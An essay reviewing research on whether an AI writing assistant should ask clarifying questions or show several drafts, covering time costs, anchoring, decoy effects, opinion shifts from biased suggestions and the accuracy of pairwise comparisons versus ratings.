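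The method also allows for users who correct the assistant after it acts. In a question-answering test with a small model, REVOIR was the only method whose combined number of questions and user corrections fell when corrections became possible. Relying on corrections can save time. Suppose the assistant writes a 200-word formal letter without asking, and a user who dislikes it takes 15 seconds to type "warmer" and then reads a second letter. If the first guess is right half the time, this takes 82.5 seconds on average, slightly more than the 75 seconds for asking first. If the assistant is more than about 62 per cent sure of its guess, writing the letter without asking is quicker. But users don't always ask for a correction, and may send a letter that is merely good enough.

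Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare asking with acting, and do not consider showing several drafts. The rule extends easily, though. The assistant works out what each move is expected to deliver, subtracts the user's time at some price, and takes the highest result. Take the formal, warm and middle drafts again, where the middle one was worth 7 to everybody and the right one of the other two was worth 10:

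| What the assistant does | Expected utility | User's time with 200-word drafts | User's time with 20-word drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the middle draft | 7 | 50 s | 5 s |
| Asks "Formal or warm?" and sends one | 10 | 75 s | 30 s |
| Shows the formal and warm drafts | 10 | 100 s | 10 s |

Suppose a minute of the user's time is worth 2 points. If the drafts are long, the assistant should ask, because asking scores 7.5, compared with 6.7 for showing both drafts and 5.3 for the other move. If the drafts are short, it should show both, which scores 9.7, compared with 9.0 for asking and 6.8 for the other move.

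This assumes that users answer the question accurately. If only 80 per cent do, the letter they get after the question is worth 8.4 on average, and asking comes to 5.9 when the letter is long. Showing both drafts is then better, even though it takes 25 seconds longer. Once accuracy drops below about 81 per cent, asking is never the best option, however much time is worth. The assistant should show both drafts if time is worth little and send the middle one if it is worth a lot. An assistant using this rule needs to know how reliably people can answer the question as well as how long it takes them.

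It is harder to find out how much a minute of the user's time is worth. *Ask Less, Ask Better* notes that this varies between users and that the assistant doesn't know it in advance. It therefore reports the value at which two ways of behaving do equally well, so each user can judge whether their own time is worth more or less than that. For the long letters, asking is worthwhile if the answers are accurate and a minute is worth no more than 7.2 points. Showing both drafts is better than sending the middle one only if a minute is worth no more than 3.6 points.

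### The cost of producing the drafts

Writing several drafts also costs money for computing. Four short wedding messages cost almost nothing, and the assistant can write them at the same time, but the cost grows with the length of the task. Suppose a coding agent needs half an hour and 5 dollars' worth of computing to build a web page. Four versions cost 20 dollars, and the developer discards three of them. If one question about the layout would work as well, asking it saves 15 dollars, and the developer doesn't have to inspect four sets of code.

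Producing several drafts can be faster than asking a question if the developer isn't there to answer. Four agents working in parallel finish in about half an hour, while one agent that stops to ask after five minutes may wait all afternoon for a reply. The extra computing time matters less than a day's delay, so several versions can make sense for a job that runs overnight.

Versions of a long task also usually have most of their work in common. An agent building a page can gather the content and build the working parts once, then produce only the layout in four versions. This works when the decisions that depend on taste come last. If the user's preference affects an early decision, such as which programming framework to use, every version needs its own run from that point on, and asking a question at the start takes much less work.

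## Do the drafts shown change what the user wants?

Extra drafts cost time and computing, and they can also influence what the user ends up wanting. Some influence is welcome. Tom has no view about gushing messages until he reads one, so the drafts have to affect him if he is to form a preference at all. The worry is that his choice will depend on things that have nothing to do with how good the messages are. This can happen in three ways:

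| Effect | What influences the user | In the wedding message |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The first or most visible draft | Tom reads a formal draft first and finds every later one too chatty |
| Fixation | The range of drafts on offer | No draft proposes a lunch to celebrate, so he never thinks of it |
| Context effects | The other drafts in the choice set | He picks C over A only because a clumsier version of C is next to it |

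The remedies differ too. Shuffling the drafts stops the same one from always coming first, but it doesn't add an option that the set lacks, such as a lunch.

### Starting from the first draft

The gamblers in Slovic's casino experiment probably priced each bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little. People who edit a draft may also adjust too little. Suppose two users both want the wedding message to have a warmth of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and both stop editing once it is within 2 points of that. The one who starts from a stiff draft at 2 stops at 6, and the one who starts from a gushing draft at 10 sends it unchanged. Their messages end up 4 points apart although their tastes are the same, and an assistant that learns from the final texts will infer that their tastes differ.

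Several drafts give the user several starting points, provided the user reads them. If the interface shows one draft and hides the others behind a button, the visible draft has most of the influence. It is hard to say how much position matters for whole drafts. Writers in Buschek and colleagues' study favoured the top of a list of phrases, but the list already put the likeliest phrases first, so position may not explain their choices.

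There is better evidence that alternatives make people more critical. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Maryam Tohidi and colleagues had people test either one interface or three that did the same job in different styles. People who saw a design alone rated it higher, and were more reluctant to criticise it, than people who saw the same design as one of three. But seeing three designs did not make people good at suggesting improvements. A user with three drafts may likewise find it easier to reject one than to say what should replace it.

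In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results* (2010), Steven Dow and colleagues had some novice designers make several web advertisements before getting any feedback, while others got feedback after each one. The first group's advertisements were more varied and attracted more clicks. This result favours offering several drafts at once over a single draft that the user keeps revising, although Dow's participants made the designs themselves and had more reason to think about them than someone choosing between drafts of a message.

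### Staying within the range on offer

In design, "fixation" means sticking to a limited set of ideas without noticing. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team that spends an hour on variations of an electric bus until an intern arrives late and asks whether anyone has considered bicycles.

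One study tested whether an image generator helps people avoid copying an example they have seen. Sixty people with some visual design experience saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features, then had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar. A third worked without help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney. Two raters who did not know the study's purpose counted how many of the example's features reappeared in each sketch.

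In the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about 24 per cent of the features when people worked without help, 33 per cent with image search and 35 per cent with Midjourney. There is strong evidence that Midjourney increased copying, and weaker evidence that it reduced the number of sketches (an estimated probability of 76 per cent) and their variety (86 per cent). People using Midjourney had less time to draw, which seems to explain why they made fewer sketches.

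Most of the copying measured in this experiment was from the experimenters' example, which all three groups had seen, though the result is often cited as proof that people get stuck on generated images. Using Midjourney didn't stop people from copying the example, perhaps because they wrote their prompts with it in mind and got back pictures that resembled it. The small difference between Midjourney and image search also suggests that looking at any pictures may have much the same effect. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues saw some participants move from copying the example to copying Midjourney's pictures, which is closer to what could happen with drafts. The experiment dates from May 2023, but the pictures from a newer version of Midjourney would still depend on what people thought to ask for.

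An assistant that plans its own variations has a similar problem. *FocusGen* (2026) criticises several design tools for basing the dimensions users can vary on the users' own input, which keeps users within their initial ideas. For example, the request to decline a wedding invitation suggests varying the tone and the reason, but not proposing a lunch.

Users can also fixate without noticing. *FocusGen* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved people's creative work but made it less varied from person to person. A thousand users could each be happy with their wedding message without knowing that the others sent roughly the same one.

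The findings are mixed. *Inkspire* (2025), which describes a sketching tool for designers, calls the experimental evidence on generative AI and fixation contradictory. The tool shows images in lower resolution because unfinished pictures are meant to leave more room for new ideas. For a letter, the equivalent would be a one-line outline, which also takes less time to read. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), a participant reported that the AI had found surprising combinations even within a range they had already explored. One person's comment doesn't establish how often surprises help, but it suggests including one draft that departs from the obvious dimensions, as long as it still does what the user asked.

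### Decoys and compromises

Suppose users are evenly split between A, the formal message without a reason, and C, the warm one. The assistant then adds a clumsier version of C, with the same content and a repeated phrase, which hardly anyone should pick. Under the logit rule, an extra draft draws users from the other drafts in proportion to their shares, so if 4 per cent of users pick the clumsy draft, A and C should get 48 per cent each.

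Marketing researchers, however, have often found that adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, but not clearly worse than the rest, can make the option it resembles more popular. This is called the decoy effect, or attraction effect. If C's share rose to 60 per cent, the assistant would overestimate how many people like warmth, because adding the clumsy draft would have caused 12 points of that share.

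Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies to find out when this happens. They randomly assigned people to choose between two options or between the same two plus a decoy, and in some studies they also varied how people learned about quality. These are the results of four of their studies, where the target is the option that the decoy resembles:

| Target | How people learned about the odds or quality | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
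|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on $516 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| Bet on $516 | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Bet on $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Bet on $33 | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Photo | 53% | 35% |
| Grape drink | Tasting it | 53% | 39% |

When numbers alone described the options, the decoy effect appeared in four studies out of five. It never appeared in the 27 studies where people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one of the options' qualities. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate any of five published experiments that had found the effect with more realistic options.

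Sometimes the decoy made its neighbour less popular, which the researchers call a repulsion effect. This was statistically clear only once, when the share of people choosing a bottled water fell from 70 to 52 per cent after the researchers added a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water. The drop for the television with a photo did not recur when they repeated the study online with about 4,000 people.

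In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Itamar Simonson defended the decoy effect, replying that a decoy naturally has little influence when people have stronger reasons for choosing or don't notice that it is worse. He maintained that well-designed studies often find the effect, especially where price is involved. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) later tested it with films, under conditions that its defenders had set out, and found no effect. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) write that experiments had demonstrated it only where people were nearly indifferent between the main options, which is also where a wrong choice harms them least.

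Letters are much more like films than tables of ratings, so decoys are probably a minor problem for drafts. An assistant could make the problem worse by labelling its drafts "warmth 8/10, brevity 6/10". In one of Frederick and colleagues' television studies, people who saw photos after rating the picture quality themselves showed a small decoy effect, as the target's share rose from 34 to 41 per cent. Repulsion may be the more likely risk with text, since a terrible warm draft could put Tom off warm messages in general.

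In the compromise effect, which Simonson described in 1989, the extra option is more extreme instead of worse. Suppose the assistant adds a draft that begins, "I actually screamed when your invitation came!!!" C was the warm extreme when the only other draft was A. Now it is the middle option, and some users who would have picked A may pick C because it looks like the safe choice.

Frederick and colleagues tested decoys, so their results don't show whether this happens with letters. It wouldn't always be a mistake, because someone who doesn't know how people usually decline an invitation may reasonably treat the drafts as a guide to what is normal and choose from the middle. That works if the assistant based its range on what people really write, but not if it added the screaming draft just for variety.

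### Side by side and one at a time

Even with a perfectly balanced set, comparing drafts is an unusual way to read a message. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed how much difference this can make. He asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and looking for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw both of these dictionaries and said what they would pay for each, while others saw only one:

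| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| B | 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

People who saw only one dictionary offered more for A, while people who saw both offered more for B. The gap between the offers from people who saw only one could by itself be due to chance, but the reversal is very unlikely to be.

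Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore goes by the cover. Someone who sees both can tell that B has twice as many entries and takes that into account.

If this is right, the reversal should disappear when people have enough information to judge the difficult feature by itself. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a test with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs, with distortion of 0.003 per cent, and the other held 20 discs, with distortion of 0.01 per cent. Students who saw one player offered more for the 20-disc player ($256 against $212), while students who saw both offered more for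 the 5-disc player ($228 against $204). Other students, who were also told that distortion usually ranges from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent, offered more for the 5-disc player whether they saw one or both.

The colleague who receives the wedding message sees only the draft the user picked, like the students who saw one dictionary. They can't tell that it is slightly warmer or a few words shorter than another draft. They will notice a joke that falls flat, because nobody needs a comparison to judge that. The user has spent a minute looking at small differences in warmth and may have accepted the joke to get the warmest draft.

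Showing drafts side by side can also favor the longer one. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinner set valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Similarly, a user comparing drafts may choose a letter with five kind sentences and one clumsy one over a letter with three kind sentences, but the recipient, who sees only the chosen letter, might have liked the shorter one better.

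Comparison can also improve a choice. Having twice as many entries is a real advantage for somebody who uses the dictionary every day, and people who saw only one dictionary couldn't appreciate it. But Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) points out that the larger dictionary may usually be worse, because it is heavier and finding a word takes longer. The number of entries looks like an objective advantage, so people can give it more weight than things that matter more in use.

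Whether a user should judge a draft alongside others or alone depends on how its readers will see it. A recruiter with a hundred cover letters compares them, so a user who compares drafts of a cover letter is judging somewhat as the recruiter will. A colleague who receives a message sees only one version. Comparing drafts is still a good way to find candidates for that message, but the user should read the chosen one alone before sending it, preferably after a short break. Hsee and colleagues note that people who see options one after another still compare them with what they remember, so reading the draft alone a second later won't quite put the user in the colleague's position.

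### When suggestions change opinions

The user's picks can be consistent and still reflect the assistant's leanings. This matters little for a wedding message, but more for a letter to a newspaper.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The others got suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

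People who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote unaided. Few accepted everything the assistant suggested, since they wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any of the model's text and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the model. Haste explains part of the effect, because it was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but the effect was still present among those who took four to six minutes.

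Their own opinions seem to have moved too. In a survey minutes after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. These are small effects from a few minutes of writing with a model that the researchers had deliberately made strongly partisan. Because the survey came so soon, we can't tell from it whether the change lasted.

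In two newer experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

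Both experiments used suggestions that appear during writing, and finished drafts may have less influence. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions in the newer study moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves when they use such suggestions, since writing a view can change one's attitude. Picking a finished letter is more like reading a ready-made argument, but the difference shrinks once the user starts editing the letter.

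Several drafts could also reduce the effect, but only if they take different positions, rather than all defending social media in different tones. Users may not notice that other positions are missing, since most participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study considered the partisan suggestions balanced and reasonable.

### Do questions distort less?

A clarifying question can also steer users through its wording and the answers it lists, though it can't anchor them on a sentence because it shows them no draft text. "Do you want to burden them with the reason?" and "Do you want to be open about the reason?" are two wordings of the same decision. In 1941 Donald Rugg found that Americans were more willing to say the government should not "allow" speeches against democracy than to say it should "forbid" them.

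A list of answers can have a much larger effect. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62 per cent chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only about 5 per cent gave an answer of that kind when they had to use their own words. "Formal or warm?" is also a short list, and a user who would have liked something funny may forget about it as easily as a user who sees two drafts. An open question can avoid this, but users like Tom may have nothing to say in reply.

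Questions can also change how carefully people read what comes next. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with planted mistakes, people who had answered questions checked less and accepted more faulty responses unchanged. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, they spent 23% less time than the others reviewing a response and 27% less time evaluating it. The differences between the groups were small to moderate, at 0.54 standard deviations for review time, 0.42 for evaluation time and 0.38 for the share of all responses accepted.

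Participants who had answered questions spent less time reviewing even when the response was correct, taking 53 seconds compared with 76 for the others. They also felt less need to double-check (5.1 compared with 5.7 on a seven-point scale), although they did not report trusting the assistant more.

It is less certain that they overlooked more mistakes. They described the planted mistake in 30 per cent of faulty responses, compared with 38 per cent in the other group, and this difference could be chance. The result is clearer within the group that answered questions, which described 23 per cent of the mistakes in parts that a question had covered and 37 per cent of those elsewhere. Even when participants said afterwards that they had spotted a mistake, they had still accepted the faulty paragraph 24 per cent of the time.

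Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. In ordinary conversation, a question followed by a suitable answer suggests that the other person has understood, so users may treat the matter as settled. Or people may be less critical of a paragraph that follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because every answer the participants gave also shaped the response.

The second explanation would apply to drafts too, since a draft the user has picked also fits their taste. The experiment had no condition with several drafts, so it can't show that drafts would have led to better checking. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took more time when they saw several analyses, but their task was to judge evidence, not to pick what they liked.

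Users probably notice a mistake more easily when only some of the drafts contain it. If one of three plans for a smart lock has it arriving in two weeks and the others within one, comparing them exposes the problem. Comparing them draws attention to other details if all three have it arriving in two weeks. Drafts from one model are likely to share mistakes because the model misreads the same request each time. An assistant should therefore check every draft against the user's stated requirements before showing any.

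### How to tell a formed preference from a distorted one

Maria had a preference before she saw any drafts, so we can compare her choice with it. Tom didn't, so nobody can check whether he picked what he really wanted. But an assistant can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the drafts, and see whether his choice changes. If it does, the order determined his choice. If he prefers C whichever draft comes first and whatever else is on the screen, his preference is at least about the messages.

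Changing the order is the easiest of these tests. Suppose half the users see A first and the other half see C first, and C gets 70 per cent of picks when it comes first but 50 per cent when it comes second. The average, 60 per cent, is a fairer estimate of C's popularity, and the 20-point gap is the effect of position. To have a good chance of detecting a change from 50 to 60 per cent, a company would need almost 400 people for each order. The test cannot identify which users the order influenced.

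The company can vary the set of drafts in the same way, using Frederick and colleagues' method as a model. Some users see A and C, while others also see the clumsy or the screaming draft. If the ratio of A choices to C choices stays about the same, the extra draft has done no harm. If it changes, the company should drop that kind of draft or adjust its response model.

Neither test detects fixation, because every version of the set comes from the same range of ideas. To detect it, the assistant could ask the user to type one line of their own before the drafts appear, then check whether any draft contains the same idea. Besides the extra typing, the drawback is that people may stick to a view once they have stated it. For this reason, Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the writing task and instead compared participants with a group that wrote without suggestions. A company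 could do the same by letting some users write without drafts and comparing what the two groups send.

Asking users whether the drafts influenced them is easier but unreliable. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 choices between situations in which they might want help with a draft. The participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it barely affected their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. People who misjudge such a simple influence are unlikely to notice the effect of a decoy.

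For a single user, the most practical test is to ask again later. If Tom chose the warmer of two drafts, the assistant can show him two drafts of a new message that differ in the same way, with the order reversed. This is better than showing him the same drafts the next day, since he may remember his choice and repeat it to be consistent. If he picks the warm draft again, his preference has held despite changes in wording, order and day. If he doesn't, his first choice may have depended on the particular drafts he was shown, or he may want something different for this message. The assistant can't tell which, but in either case it shouldn't store "likes warm messages" as a fact about him.

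## When do comparisons beat stated answers?

Which draft a user picks depends partly on the order of the drafts and on what else is on the screen, so the pick is an imperfect guide to what the user wants. Stated answers also have faults, and an assistant needs to know which faults are worse. Statisticians have long studied a narrow version of this problem, which is whether people should score each item or say which of two is better.

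At first sight, scores seem more informative than comparisons. If a user gives draft A 5 out of 10 and draft C 9, the assistant learns both that the user prefers C and that the gap is large. A user who picks C reveals only the preference. The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, seems to support this view. It holds that no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever the data describe, so a ranking calculated from scores cannot tell the assistant more than the scores did.

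Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) rejected this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* The inequality is true, but it covers only rankings calculated from the scores. People who compare two items directly may not score each one in their heads and then subtract. If they use a different and more accurate process, their comparisons contain information that their scores lack.

### Seven tasks

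To find out, the researchers gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, who either typed a number for every item or saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher number. The researchers then turned the typed numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had scored higher, and counted a tie as half an error. These are the results in the fuller version of the work, by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

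| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Time to compare | Time to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photo | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
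| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate in six of the seven tasks. The margin was wide for circles and piano notes, and two to four points for the other four. I would not rely on the small gaps, because some figures changed a lot between the two versions.

In the 2014 version, the error rate for rated distances was 46 per cent rather than 20, and the error rates for taglines were 29 per cent for comparing and 31 per cent for rating.

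The last two tasks are the most like choosing a draft, because they have no correct answers. For these, "error" means the share of answers on which people disagreed with one another. The 44 per cent rate for taglines is what you would get if people split about two to one on a typical pair. Some of that disagreement is surely a real difference in taste, which an assistant would want to learn about, rather than noise. Taglines were also the one task where rating did slightly better than comparing. The evidence for comparing is therefore weaker for matters of taste than for perceiving something with a right answer.

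People who compared items saved time mostly because they gave only about half as many replies as people who rated them. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed six of the seven tasks and counted 2,017 direct comparisons, or about seven per worker, for lists that averaged 12 items. Still, each comparison covered two items. If a user is going to read two drafts anyway, asking which is better takes less of their time than asking for a score for each.

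Rastogi and colleagues tested whether direct comparisons differ from comparisons calculated from ratings. Their test counts how often each item beats each other item in the two datasets, then shuffles responses between the datasets many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The actual difference was too large to plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.003). The test doesn't always find a difference. It found no change in teams' relative performance between two seasons of European football (p = 0.971).

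This supports the claim that people don't compare options by rating each one in their heads and subtracting. But it can't show which set of answers was closer to the truth, and because the test pooled all six tasks, it can't show whether the difference holds for taglines alone.

### How much noise is too much?

Comparisons don't measure how much better one item is than another, so they have to be less noisy than ratings to make up for the missing information. Shah and colleagues model a rating as the item's true utility plus a random error with standard deviation τ. In their model of a comparison, the person sees the true difference in utility between two items plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and picks whichever item looks better.

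If two drafts differ by one point and τ is 1, the error in the difference between their ratings has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because it combines two errors. The ratings then put the drafts in the right order 76 per cent of the time. A direct comparison does so 84 per cent of the time if σ is 1, but only 69 per cent if σ is 2. For a single pair, comparing is more likely to give the right order whenever σ is less than √2 × τ.

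With n replies spread evenly over d drafts, the assistant can estimate each draft's utility, and the average squared error is

Ratings: τ² × d/n

Comparisons: between a × σ² × d/n and b × σ² × d/n

Here a and b depend on σ and on how far apart the utilities can be, but not on n or d. So comparisons are certain to be better if b × σ² is less than τ², and ratings are certain to be better if a × σ² is more than τ². Both errors shrink at the same rate as replies come in, so if one method is clearly better for a given kind of user and task, collecting more replies won't reverse that.

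The formula is less useful for finding the threshold. With the constants that Shah and colleagues published in 2014, b is never below 80 and a is never above 0.0002. Ratings must therefore be at least nine times as noisy as comparisons before the proof guarantees that comparisons win, and comparisons must be about 70 times as noisy as ratings before it guarantees that ratings win. Nearly every realistic case lies between these limits. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose.

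Oddly, b becomes very large when comparisons contain almost no error. Users pick the worse draft more often when two drafts are close in quality, so the assistant can use the frequency of these mistakes to estimate how much better one draft is. If a user always picks the better draft, the assistant can't tell how much better it is.

The researchers also tried both methods on their own data for three of the tasks. They drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the true values from their replies, and repeated this 100 times. A match of 1 means that the estimates put the items in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they are no better than chance:

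| Task | Match with true order, comparing | Match with true order, rating | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| Distance | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Piano notes | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.444 | 0.508 |

Comparisons recovered the order better than stated answers did in all three tasks, but for spelling they were no better at recovering the values. An assistant needs only the order to deliver the user's favourite draft, but it also needs the values to judge whether a better draft is worth the time it takes to read.

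Which drafts the user compares also matters. In an ordinary chat, someone revising a letter compares each new draft with the one before. To relate the first draft to the tenth, the assistant has to add up nine uncertain differences. Shah and colleagues prove that with d drafts and n comparisons, the total squared error for such a chain grows at least as fast as d³/n. If the user compares every new draft with the same reference draft, or compares all possible pairs, the error grows only as d²/n. In their experiments with real workers, chains generally did worst and comparing all pairs did best.

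### A question can be a comparison too

A score out of ten is only one kind of stated answer. "Formal or warm?" asks for a comparison as well, between two features instead of two drafts. The wedding message allows all four combinations:

| | About features | About drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How formal should it be, from 1 to 10?" | "How good is draft A, from 1 to 10?" |
| Comparing | "Formal or warm?" | "A or C?" |

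The crowdsourcing experiments compared the two cells on the right. If their result also holds for features, it supports asking "Formal or warm?" instead of using a scale, but it doesn't support offering drafts instead of asking questions. Evidence on that choice has to come from research that compares the left column with the right, most of which is in marketing.

### Asking about products or about features

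Companies use conjoint analysis to work out how much buyers value each feature of a product from their judgements of whole products. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the example of a handheld GPS device with three features and a price, each at two levels, which makes 16 possible devices. A consumer scores each one out of 100.

The wedding message works the same way on a smaller scale, without the user having to say anything about warmth or reasons. The user's utilities for the four drafts were 5, 2, 9 and 6. The two warm drafts average 7.5 and the two formal ones average 3.5, so warmth is worth 4 points. The two drafts without a reason average 7 and the two with a reason average 4, so leaving out the reason is worth 3 points.

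The rival approach is to ask directly. In the self-explicated method, people first rate how desirable each version of a feature is, and then how important it is to them to get the best version of that feature instead of the worst. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, give the calculation:

Value of a version = importance of the feature × desirability of the version ÷ 10

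Desirability runs from 0 to 10, and the importance ratings add up to 100. Suppose a user gives tone an importance of 60 and the reason an importance of 40. If they rate the desirability of a formal tone 0, a middling one 7 and a warm one 10, the middling tone is worth 60 × 7 ÷ 10 = 42 points.

Asking people directly to rate how important each feature is has worked surprisingly well, even though a rating scale lets them call every feature important without giving anything up. Several later methods combined direct questions with judgements of whole or partial products, but Netzer and Srinivasan describe the evidence that this improves predictions as mixed. In one study they list, the direct answers alone predicted slightly better than the combination, though the difference could have been due to chance.

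A likely reason is that whole products become hard to judge as the number of features grows. Companies have run such studies with as many as 50 features, more than anyone can weigh at once. Direct questions cover the features one at a time.

Netzer and Srinivasan kept the direct questions but added the missing trade-offs. Their method has three stages:

1. People rate the versions of each feature, as before.
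2. They rank the features by importance.
3. They see two features at a time and divide 100 points between them. A split of 75 to 25 means that one matters three times as much as the other.

Ten features make 45 possible pairs, which is too many to ask about, so the program chooses each new pair based on the person's earlier answers. It then finds the importance weights that best fit all the splits.

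In two studies, one of digital cameras with 12 features and one of laptops with 14, the method predicted people's later choices between products substantially better than adaptive conjoint analysis, a widely used method that asks people to compare partly described products. In the camera study, it also beat the older self-explicated method and a newer adaptive method based on partly described products.

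The researchers were testing their own invention, and Srinivasan had been publishing on self-explicated methods since 1988, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. But another method in their survey also asked people to divide points between pairs of features, and it too predicted better than both older approaches. Of the four combinations in the table above, comparing features has the best record for products of this kind.

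Buyers understand the names and numbers used for a camera's resolution and price, and the competing methods showed people descriptions of cameras rather than actual cameras. This research is therefore a good guide to settings such as length, language or whether to give a reason. It is much less useful for judging how much enthusiasm is too much, because a label such as "warmth: high" leaves out most of what the user would react to.

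Another method in the survey resembles editing a draft. Researchers gave people a product and let them upgrade one feature at a time, under rules that rewarded honest valuations. This predicted choices better than the traditional self-explicated method. However, each person revealed preferences about only some features, so the researchers had to fill in the rest from other people's answers. An assistant that learns from edits has the same problem with the parts of a draft that the user doesn't change.

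### Experts and novices

Whether someone can answer a question about an attribute depends on what they know about the subject. Bart Knijnenburg and Martijn Willemsen tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Adaptive Preference Elicitation Methods on User Satisfaction of a Recommender System* (2009), using a system that recommends ways to save energy at home. In one version, users said how much weight they gave to attributes. In the other, they responded to example measures, and the system inferred the weights. The questions about attributes worked better for people who knew a lot about saving energy, while the examples worked better for novices.

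This fits the idea behind COPREF that some people can discuss a feature that others have to see. An expert knows how a high weight on some attribute will change the recommendations, while a novice can set the same weight without knowing what it will do.

In a later experiment, reported in *Each to His Own* (2011), Knijnenburg, Reijmer and Willemsen compared five ways of interacting with an energy-saving recommender and found mixed results. Most users, and experts in particular, were most satisfied with a version that combined the weights they stated with what the system inferred from their behaviour. Novices seemed to do better with a list of the most popular measures, which didn't use their preferences.

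Novices may also lack the knowledge to judge drafts, so offering several won't always help them. Someone who has never disputed a parking fine can tell which of three letters sounds angriest, but not which is most likely to succeed. One conventional letter may help that user more than a choice. Declining a wedding invitation is different, since almost everyone can judge whether a message sounds like them.

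A person's expertise also varies by subject. A lawyer who can specify a contract clause exactly may need to see four logos before forming any opinion about them. An assistant can often infer a user's expertise from how the request is worded. "Make it less stiff" and "cut the subordinate clauses and use contractions" may describe the same change, but the second user could probably answer a detailed question about style.

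### Evidence from language models

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested GATE, an approach in which GPT-4 asks users about their preferences. The model either made up examples for the user to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. It then had to predict the user's judgements in new cases. These judgements concerned which articles the user would want to read, when an act such as stealing is morally acceptable, and what counts as a valid email address.

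Users' replies to the model's examples and questions were often more informative than instructions they wrote themselves, and users reported that the process took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is good evidence for finding out more before acting, whether through questions or examples. It is weaker evidence about drafts, because users judged the examples one at a time rather than comparing them, and the examples were test cases that nobody intended to keep. The model, GPT-4, is also several generations old.

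Tix's study of one-page documents is closer to the wedding message. Users preferred the version written with their answers by 41 to 25, but this evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.028 suggests. That value fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that questions make documents worse, gives about 0.07.

The document with answers might have won for other reasons. Only its prompt contained an instruction to include creative, original insights. The two documents appeared in random order, but users had just typed the answers and could presumably recognise the document that used them.

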